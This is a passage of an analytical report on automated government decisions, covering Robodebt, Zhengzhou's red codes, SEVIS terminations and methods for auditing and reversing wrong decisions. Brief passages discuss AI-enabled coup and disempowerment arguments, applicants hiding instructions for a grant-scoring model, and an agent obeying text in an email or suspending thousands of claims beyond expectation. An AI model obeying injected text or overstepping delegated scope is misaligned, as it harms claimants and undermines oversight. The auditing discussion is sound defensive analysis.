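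Bovens and Zouridis limit their argument to agencies that make thousands of similar legal decisions, and leave open whether it applies to teaching, nursing or policing. They cite Groothuis and Svensson's finding that officials made most of their errors when software supported only part of a decision, because they relied on it too heavily. Bovens and Zouridis suggest that this halfway stage, with an official at a screen, may be worse than either full discretion or full automation.

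### Why rulers need officials

A stronger claim is that automation strengthens whoever runs the government. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, notes that even dictators depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers. They can refuse an order, carry it out half-heartedly or tell a journalist about it. A leader who replaced them with AI systems that obey only him would no longer have to persuade them. The report adds that governments often have legal powers they don't fully use because they lack staff. Cheap AI labour would let a leader enforce neglected laws selectively against his opponents.

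In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion without assuming that anyone plans a coup. They argue that states serve people's interests partly because they need people to pay taxes, staff the police and apply the law with some judgment. As AI takes over this work, a state can neglect its citizens with less harm to itself. They compare such a state to one funded by oil revenue, which depends less on taxpayers. They suggest that control is one reason for governments to automate, since an AI system that stays under control does not build its own power base or challenge authority on principle.

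Some steps in this reasoning rest on history and others on prediction.

| Claim | Basis |
| --- | --- |
| Officials and soldiers sometimes refuse orders | Cases, including soldiers who would not assist coups |
| States that depend less on their citizens respond to them less | Cases, mainly oil-rich states |
| Software can remove officials from routine decisions | Cases, including the two Dutch agencies |
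| Leaders will automate in order to prevent refusals | Argument |
| AI could replace enough people to make a coup possible | Argument about systems more capable than those of 2025 |

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) critiques gradual-disempowerment scenarios and identifies uninterrupted AI progress as an assumption they share. A narrower version of their claim does not need that assumption, because ordinary software may already let a government carry out one particular measure with far fewer willing people.

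Refusal also has limits. Forethought's examples include the "Saturday Night Massacre" of 1973, when President Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating him. The attorney general and his deputy both left office rather than do it. The next official in line carried out the order, though the refusals turned the dismissal into a scandal.

The number of officials needed to carry out an order matters, but so does how easily a leader can replace those who refuse. Suppose a minister orders an agency to unlawfully stop payments to 10,000 people, and each official has a one-in-five chance of refusing. If 100 caseworkers handle 100 people each, about 20 refuse and 2,000 people keep their payments. If three technicians can stop the payments centrally, the chance that none of them refuses is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. In the other 49% of cases, a refusal could protect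 all 10,000 people if the minister had no substitute. The central system is more dangerous mainly because three technicians are easier to replace than 20 caseworkers, and because fewer people learn about the order.

### Robodebt and the missing caseworker

Robodebt is the best-documented case of a government removing officials from a decision they used to make person by person. According to a summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission's report, Australia's Department of Human Services developed the proposal, and the social services minister put it forward as a budget measure in 2015. It was meant to recover overpayments going back to the 2010–11 financial year.

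Claimants had to report their income every fortnight, according to Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful robodebt findings laid bare*. The department checked those reports against tax-office data, but the data often gave only a total for a longer period, so the software divided the total equally among the fortnights.

A hypothetical worker earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and earns nothing for the next 13. She claims a benefit only while out of work and reports her income correctly. The benefit is A$600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$200.

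| | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights out of work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Actual income per fortnight | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Benefit received per fortnight | None claimed | A$600 |
| Averaged income per fortnight | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit allowed on the averaged figure | None claimed | A$200 |
| False debt | None | A$400 × 13 = A$5,200 |

The annual total of A$26,000 is correct in both versions. The error comes from applying a fortnightly rule to an average. Averaging can also hide an overpayment. If she had earned A$400 a fortnight in the first half of the year while claiming benefit and had not reported it, the average would have been A$200, too low to reduce her benefit. Carney notes that the method assumed stable earnings, even though the departments already had data showing that many claimants' earnings were irregular.

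Before the scheme, compliance officers looked into such discrepancies themselves. They could ask an employer for payroll records, and generally used averaging only when they had no better evidence. From July 2016 the software found the discrepancy and sent the claimant a letter telling her to confirm or correct her income online. If she did not reply, or could not document her fortnightly earnings, the software could calculate a debt from the average. Someone who had worked in a café in 2010 might need six-year-old payslips. The first letters also did not give the telephone number of the department's compliance helpline. The Dutch fines agency had also at first sent out penalties with no telephone number on them.

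Carney identifies three legal faults: the department used average income where the law required actual fortnightly income, made claimants disprove their debts, and lacked adequate evidence for the debts it raised. An officer who had to sign each debt could have noticed any of these, but could not have kept up with the scheme. Officers had previously reviewed about 20,000 cases a year, while by late 2016 the scheme was sending claimants more than 20,000 letters a week, according to LSJ's *Crude cruel and unlawful robodebt royal commission findings*. The same officers would have had to work about 52 times as fast to check every case behind those letters. Before the scheme, the shortage of staff had limited how many people the government could pursue on weak evidence.

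### Why tribunal rulings did not stop it

Claimants could challenge a debt at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, and some won. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* records that the tribunal's first tier ruled against income averaging in many cases, but the scheme stayed in place until 2019. Carney, who sat on the tribunal, made some of those rulings in 2017.

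The tribunal's rulings bound the department only in the case being decided, and the tribunal did not normally publish first-tier decisions. The department could therefore cancel a winning claimant's debt and keep averaging other claimants' incomes. It did not appeal to the second tier, where a published ruling against it would have been harder to ignore. Later claimants had no easy way to learn that the tribunal had already rejected income averaging.

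The scheme began to collapse in November 2019, when the government conceded a Federal Court case brought by Deanna Amato, a claimant. The court declared her debt invalid. In 2020 the government settled a class action and reduced to zero every debt that relied wholly or partly on averaging, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission Overview of Final Report* (2024). Carney puts the eventual cost of repayments, write-offs and settlements at A$2.4 billion.

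The Royal Commission reported in July 2023 and described the scheme as "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", words Albanese quoted in his statement as prime minister, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. The commission found that the scheme had produced inaccurate results and broken the Social Security Act's rules for calculating income. It also found that government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging was inconsistent with the law, but the proposal that went to cabinet did not mention the problem. The commissioner concluded that Scott Morrison, the minister who brought the proposal, had allowed cabinet to be misled. Morrison rejected that finding.

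This history only partly supports the cooperation argument. The department no longer needed an officer's agreement to raise a debt, so officers' doubts did not slow it down. But many people at higher levels still had to cooperate, and most of them did. Carney cites researchers who blame an "overly responsive" public service, meaning one too eager to please ministers, and one of these researchers denies that Robodebt was a failure of technology at all. Ministers automated the work to save money, and the record does not suggest that they did it to get rid of disobedient staff.

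### Red codes for bank depositors

In 2022, officials in China used the pandemic health code system for political control. People had to show a code on their phones to take a train or enter a building. A green code let them through, while a red one meant quarantine. That April, several rural banks in Henan province froze withdrawals, and depositors planned to travel to the provincial capital, Zhengzhou, to demand their money. In June, many of them found that their codes had turned red, although they had no known contact with the virus.

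Zhengzhou's disciplinary authorities announced on 22 June that officials had given red codes to 1,317 depositors. The authorities punished five people, including two senior officials who had decided on the red codes without authority.

Without the health code, the city would have needed police at stations and hotels to turn away depositors who were plainly not ill. Each officer would have known what she was doing and could have refused. With the code, the city still needed station guards to cooperate, but they saw a red screen, followed the normal rule, and could not tell that they were helping to prevent a protest. This weakens refusal even in systems that rely on a person to enforce decisions, because people cannot object to an order they do not know about.

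The plan soon failed. Depositors compared their phones, the story spread on social media, and the city announced the punishments within about two weeks. Hundreds of depositors protested in Zhengzhou in July. But outsiders could not check whether anyone more senior had known about the order.

### Student records terminated in bulk

In the spring of 2025, U.S. immigration officials terminated the records of thousands of foreign students in SEVIS, the federal database that tracks whether these students are complying with the terms of their stay. University staff normally update these records and can ask a student what happened before reporting a problem. This time officials changed the records themselves, and many universities found out only when they checked the database.

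Officials told a federal court in Washington that they had run about 1.3 million names through the National Crime Information Center, a police database maintained by the FBI. The search produced about 6,400 matches. A match could come from an arrest or a charge that never led to a conviction. Akshar Patel, a student in Texas, was matched because of a 2018 reckless-driving charge that prosecutors had dropped. His name was on a list of 734 students, and an official ordered the termination of every record on it within a day of receiving it. One person working all 24 hours would have had less than two minutes for each student.

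Students sued across the country, and dozens of judges ordered the government to restore records. On 25 April the government said it would reactivate them while it wrote a new policy. It also argued that ending a SEVIS record did not in itself end a student's lawful status, but universities had already told some students to stop working or attending classes.

People, rather than a machine alone, made the important decisions here, but the officials who ran the search had never met the students. The university staff who had met the students had no part in the decision, and the bulk search made it possible to leave them out. Congress and the courts examine citizenship checks for voters and benefit claimants under different rules, but those checks can exclude local officials in the same way.

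### The case for central rules

Local officials can also use their freedom to harm people, as the Dutch student grants show. Voter registration in Mississippi was a far worse case. The state let county registrars choose which passage of its constitution an applicant had to explain, and then judge the answer. It expected them to use this power to keep Black citizens from voting, and they did. A registrar who was free to refuse an unjust order was also free to refuse a qualified voter. The Voting Rights Act of 1965 suspended such tests and allowed federal examiners to register voters. According to the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights, registration among Black adults in Mississippi rose from 6.7% before the Act to 59.8% in 1967.

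Bovens and Zouridis make the same point about bias. Software that calculates a grant has no information about whether the applicant came by car. They would handle unusual cases through hardship clauses, which let a person ask for an exception, rather than restore officials' old freedom.

Investigators can also look for whoever wrote a central rule. In Zhengzhou, the authorities could count 1,317 red codes and name the people who had decided on them. If a thousand police officers had each turned one depositor away, nobody could have produced that figure. Australia could cancel all the debts it had calculated by averaging together, because one method had produced them.

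But a record is of little use to people who cannot obtain it. The Royal Commission could compel officials to hand over documents, but claimants could not. According to Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), the commission issued 180 notices demanding documents, received more than 958,000 documents and held 303 hours of hearings. The people responsible could have been identified from 2015 onward, but doing so took eight years and an inquiry with legal powers.

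### Evidence that would separate the two views

Both sides can explain the three cases, so more cases like them will not settle the argument. One useful test would be to take, say, 1,000 old Australian discrepancies that officers investigated by hand before automation, establish the true debt in each, and apply averaging to the same files. If averaging created 400 false debts and the officers had created 40, the officers had been protecting people. If the officers had created 350, removing them did claimants much less harm. Researchers would also need to check who received the benefit of the doubt, because officers who spared mostly people like themselves would support the case for central rules.

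A second test would compare how governments carry out unlawful instructions with and without automation. Researchers could record how many people had to cooperate, how many refused, and how long the practice lasted after the first warning. The red codes and the student terminations each lasted weeks, whereas Robodebt's averaging continued for more than two years after the first tribunal rulings against it. One likely reason is that depositors and students quickly learned that many others had the same problem, while each Robodebt claimant received a private letter about their own past earnings.

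Different motives for automating would leave different evidence. If leaders automate to escape refusals, we would expect their internal papers to mention disobedient staff, and we would expect them to automate the offices where staff refuse most often. If they mainly want savings, we would expect them to start with the offices that handle the most cases. Robodebt fits the savings motive.

Researchers would also have to find abuses that never became public. All three schemes came to light because people noticed a letter, a red screen or a terminated record. People may never notice a threshold change that causes a few hundred more refusals each month, or a local official who refuses that many people. An inspector could randomly sample both rule changes and individual officials' refusals, then establish who had asked for each one and whether the law allowed it.

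## Can an outsider establish what the system did?

How an auditor can investigate why an agency refused someone depends on what the agency lets her see. With no access, she can still test the system from outside. If the agency opens its files, she can check a sample of decisions, rerun old cases, compare the code with the law, or examine a trained model and its data. Each of these methods requires the agency to disclose more than the one before, and even full access leaves some faults hidden.

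### Testing from outside

An outsider can test the system by submitting chosen inputs and comparing the results. Researchers have tested car dealers this way, sending buyers who differ in sex or race but bargain identically. An auditor of a benefits system could submit two applications that differ only in nationality. If the system repeatedly refuses only one of them, she has evidence of unequal treatment without reading any code. But she can't tell whether somebody wrote a rule about nationality or a trained model picked up the difference from old cases. She also learns nothing about combinations of answers she didn't try, and a form with 30 yes-or-no questions has more than a billion possible combinations.

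Government systems are harder to test than car dealers because a fictitious claim for a real benefit can be a crime. The agency would therefore have to provide a test copy, which may not match the live system. An outside test would also miss Dana Marsh's error. A tester could report £900 of café wages a hundred times and get the right answer each time, because the fault appears only when another person's employer leaves a number out of its payroll file. Real claimants who compare their letters have a better chance of noticing it.

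### Sampling decided cases

An auditor with access to case files can draw decisions at random, establish the right answer in each and count the errors. Suppose she checks 300 and finds none. If the true error rate were at least 1%, the chance of 300 correct decisions in a row would be at most 0.99^300, or about 4.9%. She can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. For other error-free samples, the limit is roughly three divided by the number of cases, so 3,000 correct decisions would lower it to about 0.1%.

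An auditor who samples cases at random may find few errors even when a system has wrongly flagged thousands of people. In a hypothetical check of a million claimants, a system wrongly flags 9,950 eligible people and misses 500 ineligible ones, an error rate of 1.05%. A random sample of 300 claimants would contain about three errors, with a 4% chance of containing none. A random sample of 300 flagged claimants would contain about 207.

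An outside auditor also has to sample people the system did not flag. Some of them are ineligible claimants whom it missed. Others may be getting too little money, which software that looks only for overpayments will never flag. The flagged cases alone can't show whether the system overlooks one group's overpayments while pursuing another's. For example, the National Audit Office's 38% figure for HMRC's travel-data matches covers only investigated flags, not claimants abroad whom the data missed.

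Errors among unflagged people can be rare and therefore hard to find. In the invented agency, 500 of the 985,550 unflagged claimants are ineligible, or about one in 1,970. The auditor would have to check about 5,900 of them to have a 95% chance of finding one. She could focus on cases just below the flagging threshold, where she expects more errors, but would then have to adjust the result before applying it to everyone.

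These calculations assume that the auditor chooses the cases and can establish the truth in each. If she sees only the matched wage total in Marsh's file, she will probably count the flag as correct. She also cannot tell from an error rate alone what caused the errors.

### Replaying a case from the decision log

To find out what caused a decision, an auditor can rerun the old case with the same data and software version. If the result differs, someone may have changed the original output by hand, the agency may have used a different version from the one it claims, or the software may produce different results from identical facts.

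Replaying Marsh's case would produce the same flag, because the system would apply the same loose match to the same payroll file. Replay tests whether the system followed its own rules, but it can't show that the data were true. The auditor learns more if she then changes one input. If she removes the warehouse wages and the flag disappears, she knows the record of those wages caused it.

An outsider can establish what the system did only if the agency kept a decision log, which records the data, the rule or model version, the output and any human action for each decision. The table shows what a useful entry would contain.

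| Field | Entry in Marsh's case | What the auditor can check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Entry and case number | Entry 501, with Marsh's claim number | Whether any entries are missing |
| Times | When the data arrived, the software decided and the payment stopped | Whether anyone had time to intervene |
| Input data and source | Café and warehouse payroll records, exactly as received | Whether the data were wrong or out of date |
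| Match evidence | Name and date of birth agreed; national insurance number missing | Whether the records belong to the same person |
| Software version and settings | Rule version, £1,200 limit, two-month threshold | Whether the agency used the rule it had approved |
| Model version and random numbers | None used | Whether a score or a random selection can be repeated |
| Output and reasons | £2,000 a month, over the limit for two months | Whether the result follows from the data |
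| Action | Withhold £400 | Whether the action matched the output |
| Human action | None before the payment stopped | Who reviewed the case, what they saw, how long they took and why they decided as they did |
| Notice | The exact letter sent to Marsh | Whether she could have identified the mistake |
| Later changes | Review, appeal, correction, and other agencies that received the flag | Whether the agency put the error right everywhere |
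| Link to the previous entry | A code calculated from entry 500 | Whether anybody has altered the log |

The version field has to cover both the agency's own program and the components it relies on. Most software uses components that other people maintain, and the same code can behave differently when one of them changes. A model that adjusts itself after every decision is even harder to record, because the agency would have to save its state each time.

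An agency also has to keep the log long enough for an outsider to examine past decisions. The EU AI Act will require organisations that use high-risk systems to keep automatically generated logs for at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise. But under Robodebt, the government asked people about earnings from six years before. Keeping logs for a long time also creates a privacy risk because they hold a person's most sensitive records in one place, so the agency should restrict access and record who reads them.

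### Comparing the code with the law

Replaying decisions made under Colorado's cancer rule would have produced the same results for as long as the rule stayed in the software. An auditor could have found the rule by listing the legal conditions for Medicaid and looking for the code that applied each one. Reading code also makes testing more efficient. If the program treats all earnings above £1,200 alike, an auditor can test £1,200 and £1,200.01 and skip the thousands of higher values.

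Even a careful reader can still miss things in a long program. Security experts have overlooked hidden changes in widely used network equipment for years. A setting such as Marsh's two-month threshold may be stored outside the code. The code also doesn't prove that the agency was running it on the day in question.

Agencies often refuse to release code. In Spain, electricity companies use a government program called BOSCO to check whether a customer qualifies for a discount for vulnerable people. A configuration fault had reportedly affected thousands of customers. In 2018 Civio, a foundation that campaigns for open government, asked for the program's specifications, test results and source code. Spain's transparency council granted the first two but refused the source code, and two courts upheld the refusal. Civio's *Transparency of public-sector algorithms at stake* (2025) describes the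 state's reliance on intellectual property as an excuse.

The government's security objection was stronger. A ministry technology official testified that attackers could study the code to find weaknesses that nobody else knew about. They might then access records showing a person's income, disability or history as a victim of domestic violence, and the ministry would struggle to detect the attack.

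The Tribunal Supremo's *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (2025), a judgment of Spain's Supreme Court, ordered the government to give Civio BOSCO's code. The court accepted that disclosure can create risks, but held that an agency can't rely on that general claim alone, and the government had not described the risks to BOSCO precisely enough. Publication can also help people find and fix weaknesses, and Spain had already published the code of its Covid contact-tracing app. Disclosure mattered more because BOSCO gave refused applicants no reason, and an error in it would affect many people at once. The court reasoned that a description of how the program worked was not enough, because people needed the code to check whether it followed the regulations.

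Under the ruling, transparency may "on occasion" require access to source code, particularly where automated decisions concern social rights, but this does not extend to every government program. Civio had also proposed access to only the part of the code that makes the decision. This narrower remedy would have met much of the security objection, and other courts could order it where connected databases are at greater risk.

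Agencies also object that people who know the rules will game them. This objection is weak for BOSCO, since published regulations already set out who qualifies, and an applicant who uses them to qualify has done nothing wrong. It matters more for a system that selects claims for investigation. If claimants learned that a third change of address triggers a review, dishonest ones would avoid reporting a third. The agency could select some claims at random, so that nobody is sure to avoid review, and let an auditor inspect the criteria used to select the rest in confidence.

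### Examining a model and its training data

An auditor of a trained model also needs its training data, because no official wrote the rule the model applies. Rotterdam used a model to predict welfare fraud. According to the Dutch magazine Compact, the city's court of audit warned in 2021 that the model might be using gender and residential area. The interior minister later declined to order a national investigation, partly because municipalities were responsible for such inquiries.

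Rotterdam stopped using the model in 2021. In 2023, the newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the magazine WIRED published an analysis of the model and its training data, both of which they had obtained. The model used 315 inputs. The journalists changed one characteristic at a time and found that being a woman, having children or speaking poor Dutch could raise a person's score. An outside test could have suggested the same pattern, but access to the model let the journalists measure how much each input mattered.

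Access to the data also has limits. Rotterdam's model learned from people the city had already investigated. If investigators had chosen those people partly out of prejudice, the data could not show how much fraud the city would have found among everyone else, and only new, random investigations could establish that.

Amsterdam tried to avoid Rotterdam's mistakes with Smart Check, a model that selected welfare applications for further investigation. Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw reported the results in 2025. The developers left out nationality and gender, but early tests showed the model wrongly flagging people with a migration background more often. To correct this, the developers gave some training cases more weight. When the city tried the model on live applications in 2023, it wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often instead, and it did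 not select cases better than officials. The city abandoned it. Tests on old cases had not predicted how the corrected model would perform on new applications, which is a reason to repeat the sampling after launch.

### What national auditors found in the Netherlands

The Rotterdam and Amsterdam inquiries each examined one model. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022) covered nine, from a program that finds the address for a traffic fine to a system that helps decide whether someone is medically fit to drive. Three of the nine met all the auditors' basic requirements.

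Some agencies knew little more about their systems than outsiders did. The identity-data office had outsourced its program for checking the quality of passport photographs and could not itself verify that the program judged them correctly, which could lead to discrimination. The police did not check their crime-forecasting system for bias. Six of the nine organisations did not know which staff had access to the algorithm and its data, so an auditor who found an altered record there might be unable to tell who could have altered it.

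The auditors examined whether agencies controlled their systems, not how many decisions were wrong. An agency with poor controls can still make mostly correct decisions, and one with good controls can make many wrong ones. The auditors also chose the nine partly because they seemed risky, so the two-thirds figure is not an estimate for the whole government.

The number of systems is a bigger obstacle than technical opacity. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Understanding algorithms* (2021) found that the algorithms it audited could be analysed and were not "black boxes". DutchNews' *Government use of AI unregulated and open to risk* (2024) reports a count of 433 AI systems that the Dutch government was using or had tested, about half of them without a proper risk assessment.

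### Showing that nobody rewrote the log

An auditor can rely on a log only if it has not been altered. If a manager at Marsh's agency, facing a lawsuit, changed "no review before payment stopped" to "reviewed by officer 12", an auditor could not tell from an ordinary file that the entry had been edited.

A hash, a short code that a standard procedure calculates from a file, can reveal the edit. Anyone can recalculate it from the file, changing a single letter produces a different code, and nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same code. In a tamper-evident log, each entry includes the hash of the one before it. Marsh's entry is number 501, so entry 502 contains its hash, and entry 503 contains the hash of 502. Once the manager edits entry 501, its hash no longer matches the one in entry 502.

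The manager could recalculate entry 502 and every later entry, and the chain would look sound again. The agency therefore has to send the latest hash to somebody outside its control, such as a court or the national auditor, perhaps every evening. The manager can't change that copy, so if he rewrites anything from before the hash was last sent, the chain will no longer match it.

A hash chain does not prevent an official from writing a false entry, or the agency from stopping a payment without logging it. An auditor can look for missing entries by comparing the log with the payment system. If the agency stopped 14,450 payments and the log contains 14,200 entries, 250 payments need explaining.

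### Committing to a rule before using it

An agency with a legitimate reason to keep a rule secret can still prove later which rule it had chosen. Suppose Marsh's agency wants to use a new fraud rule from 1 April without publishing it. In March it calculates a code from the rule and a long random number, known as the opening key, and prints the code in an official gazette. This code is called a cryptographic commitment, and it reveals nothing about the rule. Without the random number, someone who suspected that the rule used a threshold in months could calculate the code for one month, two months and so on until one matched.

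If Marsh sues in September, the agency gives the court the rule and the key. The court's expert recalculates the code and compares it with the gazette. A match proves that the agency had this exact rule in March and did not write it after the dispute began.

The agency must still connect the rule to Marsh's case. When it made the decision, it should have committed to her data and the result as well, and logged which rule it applied. The expert can then run the rule on the data and check whether it gives the same result. One match is only moderate evidence that the agency used this rule, since a different rule might also have stopped her payment. If the expert replays 5,000 committed decisions and all of them match, any other rule the agency might have used would have to give the same results in all 5,000 cases.

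An agency that says it has lost the key can't prove anything, and a court could then assume the worst about the rule. If the rule or data must stay secret even from the public checking them, a zero-knowledge proof can show that the committed rule, applied to the committed data, gives the committed result, without revealing any of the three. *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* (2017) proposes such a system, which also prevents back-dating.

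Random selection needs similar protection. An official who wanted to investigate a particular critic could keep drawing random numbers until the critic's name came up. The agency can prevent this by committing to the list of claimants and then using a number from a public draw.

None of these methods makes a rule fair. *Accountable Algorithms*, by Joshua Kroll and colleagues, argued that technical tools can ensure fairness better than demanding transparency can. Kim (2017) replied in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination* that bias often comes from wider social processes and not from the code. Marsh's agency could commit to its matching criterion, apply it identically to everyone, and still harm people with common names.

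### Remote attestation and AI agents

Commitments and replays show that a rule is consistent with past decisions. Remote attestation is meant to provide evidence of which software ran. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes remote attestation for agencies that use a language model to help score research grant applications. The agency wants to keep the model and scoring criteria secret from applicants, who might otherwise tailor their applications to the model, but it has to show an appeal board that it treated all applicants as promised.

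The agency first publishes a signed list of hashes for the approved model, criteria, instructions and supporting software. The model then runs in a sealed area of a chip that even the computer's operator can't read. The chip calculates and signs hashes of what it has loaded, and an independent verifier compares them with the published list. For each application, the system adds a signed and dated record to a tamper-evident log. The record contains the result and hashes of the original file, the cleaned-up text and the exact input to the model. An auditor can confirm that the approved model processed the application as submitted and that nobody changed the score afterwards.

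Bicakci states that this does not prove the score was right, since a biased model or bad criteria can pass every check. The method also relies on the chip manufacturer's security. Applicants may hide instructions to the model in their documents, and the cleaning step can't catch all of them. An agency that maintains its own list of approved versions has a conflict of interest, so Bicakci would prefer an independent body to hold the list. The paper describes a design and reports no trial, so its cost in a working agency is unknown.

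AI agents require more detailed records than systems that only produce scores, because agents also take actions. Suppose an official tells an agent to resolve the discrepancy in Marsh's wages. The agent reads the payroll file, emails the warehouse, reads the reply and suspends her benefit. A log that contains only the suspension would omit the step that caused it. The agent might even have mistaken text in the reply for an instruction.

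Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, argue that it must be possible to trace every consequential action to a person, confirm that the person had delegated that much authority, and contest the action afterwards. They found few documented systems that reliably allow all three. For each tool call, their scheme would record the chain of people and agents behind the request, the operation, its target and details, the permission it relied on, the time, and the information that prompted it. The agency should also save what each tool returned, because the tool may return something different when an auditor replays the case later.

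Even a complete record may not reveal a problem that builds up across many actions. An agent with permission to suspend doubtful claims could suspend 5,000 in a night, each suspension within its authority, when the official who delegated the task had expected about 20. Surapani and colleagues identify how to limit such accumulated actions as one of the main unsolved problems.

### Proving a fault in court

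Counsel's *The presumption that computers are reliable* explains that courts in England and Wales presume a computer worked correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. In principle, a person disputing a computer record needs only a little such evidence. The side relying on the record must then prove that it is reliable, to the criminal standard if the trial is a criminal one.

A person challenging a system's output can struggle to get even a little evidence when the other side holds the logs. Horizon was an accounting system that Fujitsu supplied to the Post Office. When it showed money missing from a branch, the Post Office often demanded repayment from the sub-postmaster in charge or prosecuted them. Legal Cheek's *Legal presumption in spotlight* reports more than 900 wrongful prosecutions. The sub-postmasters could say that the figures were wrong, but Fujitsu held the records of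 known errors that could have supported their claims.

In December 2019, the High Court found that faults in Horizon could create false shortfalls and that Fujitsu staff could change branch accounts remotely, which the Post Office had long denied. A hash chain would have accepted such a change as a new entry. To protect the sub-postmaster, the log would also have needed a reliable signature showing who made each entry.

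Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone using computer evidence to show that the system was working properly. After the section was repealed, the common-law presumption that computers work properly applied instead. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) says that civil courts lost an equivalent requirement in 1995 and that no presumption replaced it, although other accounts describe the presumption as applying to courts generally. This disagreement matters to benefit claimants because their appeals are not criminal trials.

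In January 2025, the Ministry of Justice opened a 12-week call for evidence on the presumption in criminal cases (New Law Journal, *Computer evidence under scrutiny*, 2025). The ministry warned that making prosecutors prove that every device worked could slow cases down, according to Law Society Gazette's *PO scandal sparks review of computer rules*. The presumption still applied later that year, when Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* called for urgent reform. Thimbleby's *A framework to update the Common Law presumption* (December 2025) also argued for changing it. In October 2026, it was unclear whether the government had decided to do so.

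Courts could avoid most of the delay by asking for more evidence only where a case depends on a complex system. The organisation would have to disclose its error log, the software version and a replay of the disputed record, while a prosecutor relying on an ordinary phone would not. This would have helped the sub-postmasters more than it would help Marsh, because her agency's computer worked as its designers intended. She has to dispute the match between two people, and a presumption that computers work correctly should not settle that.

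Software may soon also influence which evidence a defendant receives. In July 2026, the UK government accepted recommendations to let police use AI to sort and summarise material from investigations, according to the Home Office's *AI to speed up justice under major disclosure reforms*. Mondaq's *Disclosure's Black Box* objects that the defence may be unable to find out why a system classed a document as irrelevant, and imagines a fraud case with five million documents. If the system rejected 4.9 million of them and prosecutors found nothing useful to the defence in a random sample of 300 rejected documents, the rest could still include as many as 49,000 useful ones.

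## Can wrong decisions be reversed in time and in bulk?

After someone proves that a system made a mistake, reversing it still requires the agency to cancel all the wrong decisions and undo their effects. If Dana Marsh shows a tribunal that the agency credited her with a stranger's wages, she recovers only her own £400. About a hundred other people with common names may have lost payments through the same match, and the agency may have sent some of the false wage records to other offices.

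### Seven steps and the records they need

| Step | In Marsh's case | Records needed | What happens without them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stop new decisions | The agency switches off matching on name and date of birth | A list of every program that uses the criterion | Another program keeps merging strangers' wages |
| Find everyone affected | It searches for every flag that relied on such a match | Decision logs and current addresses | Only people who complain get help |
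| Restore the earlier position by default | It puts each claim back as it was before the flag | A copy of the claim from before the change | Staff have to reconstruct each claim by hand |
| Correct copies elsewhere | It tells the council that cut her council tax support | A list of who received the flag and what they did with it | The council keeps acting on the error or sends it back |
| Repay | It pays the missing £400 for each month, with interest | A ledger of money withheld, fined or set off against other debts | It repays too little |
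| Compensate | It covers her landlord's charge for late rent | Evidence of what the decision led to | She has to prove an old loss herself |
| Reopen expired appeals | It reviews cases that people lost or never challenged | The date and outcome of each decision and appeal | The people who have waited longest get nothing |

Restoring by default means the claimant doesn't have to prove anything first. The agency can still open a new inquiry into a claim it has good reason to doubt.

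A small number of decisions can be reversed quickly. DUO, the Dutch student finance agency, planned to reverse decisions for 625 people after an error in a student payment. According to a document published by the Eerste Kamer, the Dutch Senate, DUO put these cases on hold and aimed to revise them within four to six weeks. It would then send new decisions, correct the amounts it had offset against student debts, and pay what it owed.

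### Four reversals

Of the four larger reversals below, one took six days, another took more than eight years, and two are still unfinished.

| | English exam grades | Michigan's MiDAS | Dutch student grants | Dutch childcare benefits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong decisions | August 2020 | October 2013 to August 2015 | 2012 to June 2023, with pilots from 2009 | From about 2005 |
| Time to discovery | Days | About two years | About 11 years | About 12 years |
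| Time from discovery to reversal | Under a week | More than eight years to the settlement payments | Two years to the first repayments; completion expected in 2028 | Main assessments finished in 2025; further damages still unpaid in late 2026 |
| People affected | About 39% of teachers' A-level grades lowered | About 40,000 wrongly accused | About 10,000 penalised and 12,000 only visited | About 69,500 parents applied; about 42,000 compensated |
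| Cost | No repayments, but higher grades | $20 million settlement | About €141 million planned | Over €1.7 billion by the end of 2025, before further damages and running costs |

England cancelled its school exams in 2020 because of the pandemic. Ofqual, the exam regulator, used a statistical model to adjust the grades teachers expected their students to get. Research Professional News' *U-turn over exams fiasco sees A level students get teacher-assessed grades* reports that this lowered about 39% of them by at least one grade. Students received their A-level results on 13 August. Four days later, the government conceded in *GCSE and A level students to receive centre assessment grades* that the process had produced too many inconsistent and unfair outcomes, and said each student would get the higher of the teacher's grade and the calculated one. Schools received the revised A-level grades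 on 19 August, according to *Coronavirus COVID-19 cancellation of GCSEs, AS and A levels in 2020* (2020).

Ofqual could act so fast because it already held a teacher's grade for nearly every student. Most private candidates, who study outside a school, had no such grade to restore. The education magazine Tes reported that only 3,300 of them received A-level grades that summer. The others had to wait for autumn exams.

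Michigan's unemployment agency spent $52 million on MiDAS, a system that decided by itself whether claimants had committed fraud. The state later acknowledged that nobody had double-checked MiDAS's conclusions and that it had automatically added large penalties, according to Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants falsely accused*. Michigan Public's *Judge OKs list of people eligible for 20 million unemployment fraud settlement* (2023) reports the agency's estimate that it wrongly accused about 40,000 people. The state took money or tax refunds from some of them before they could defend themselves.

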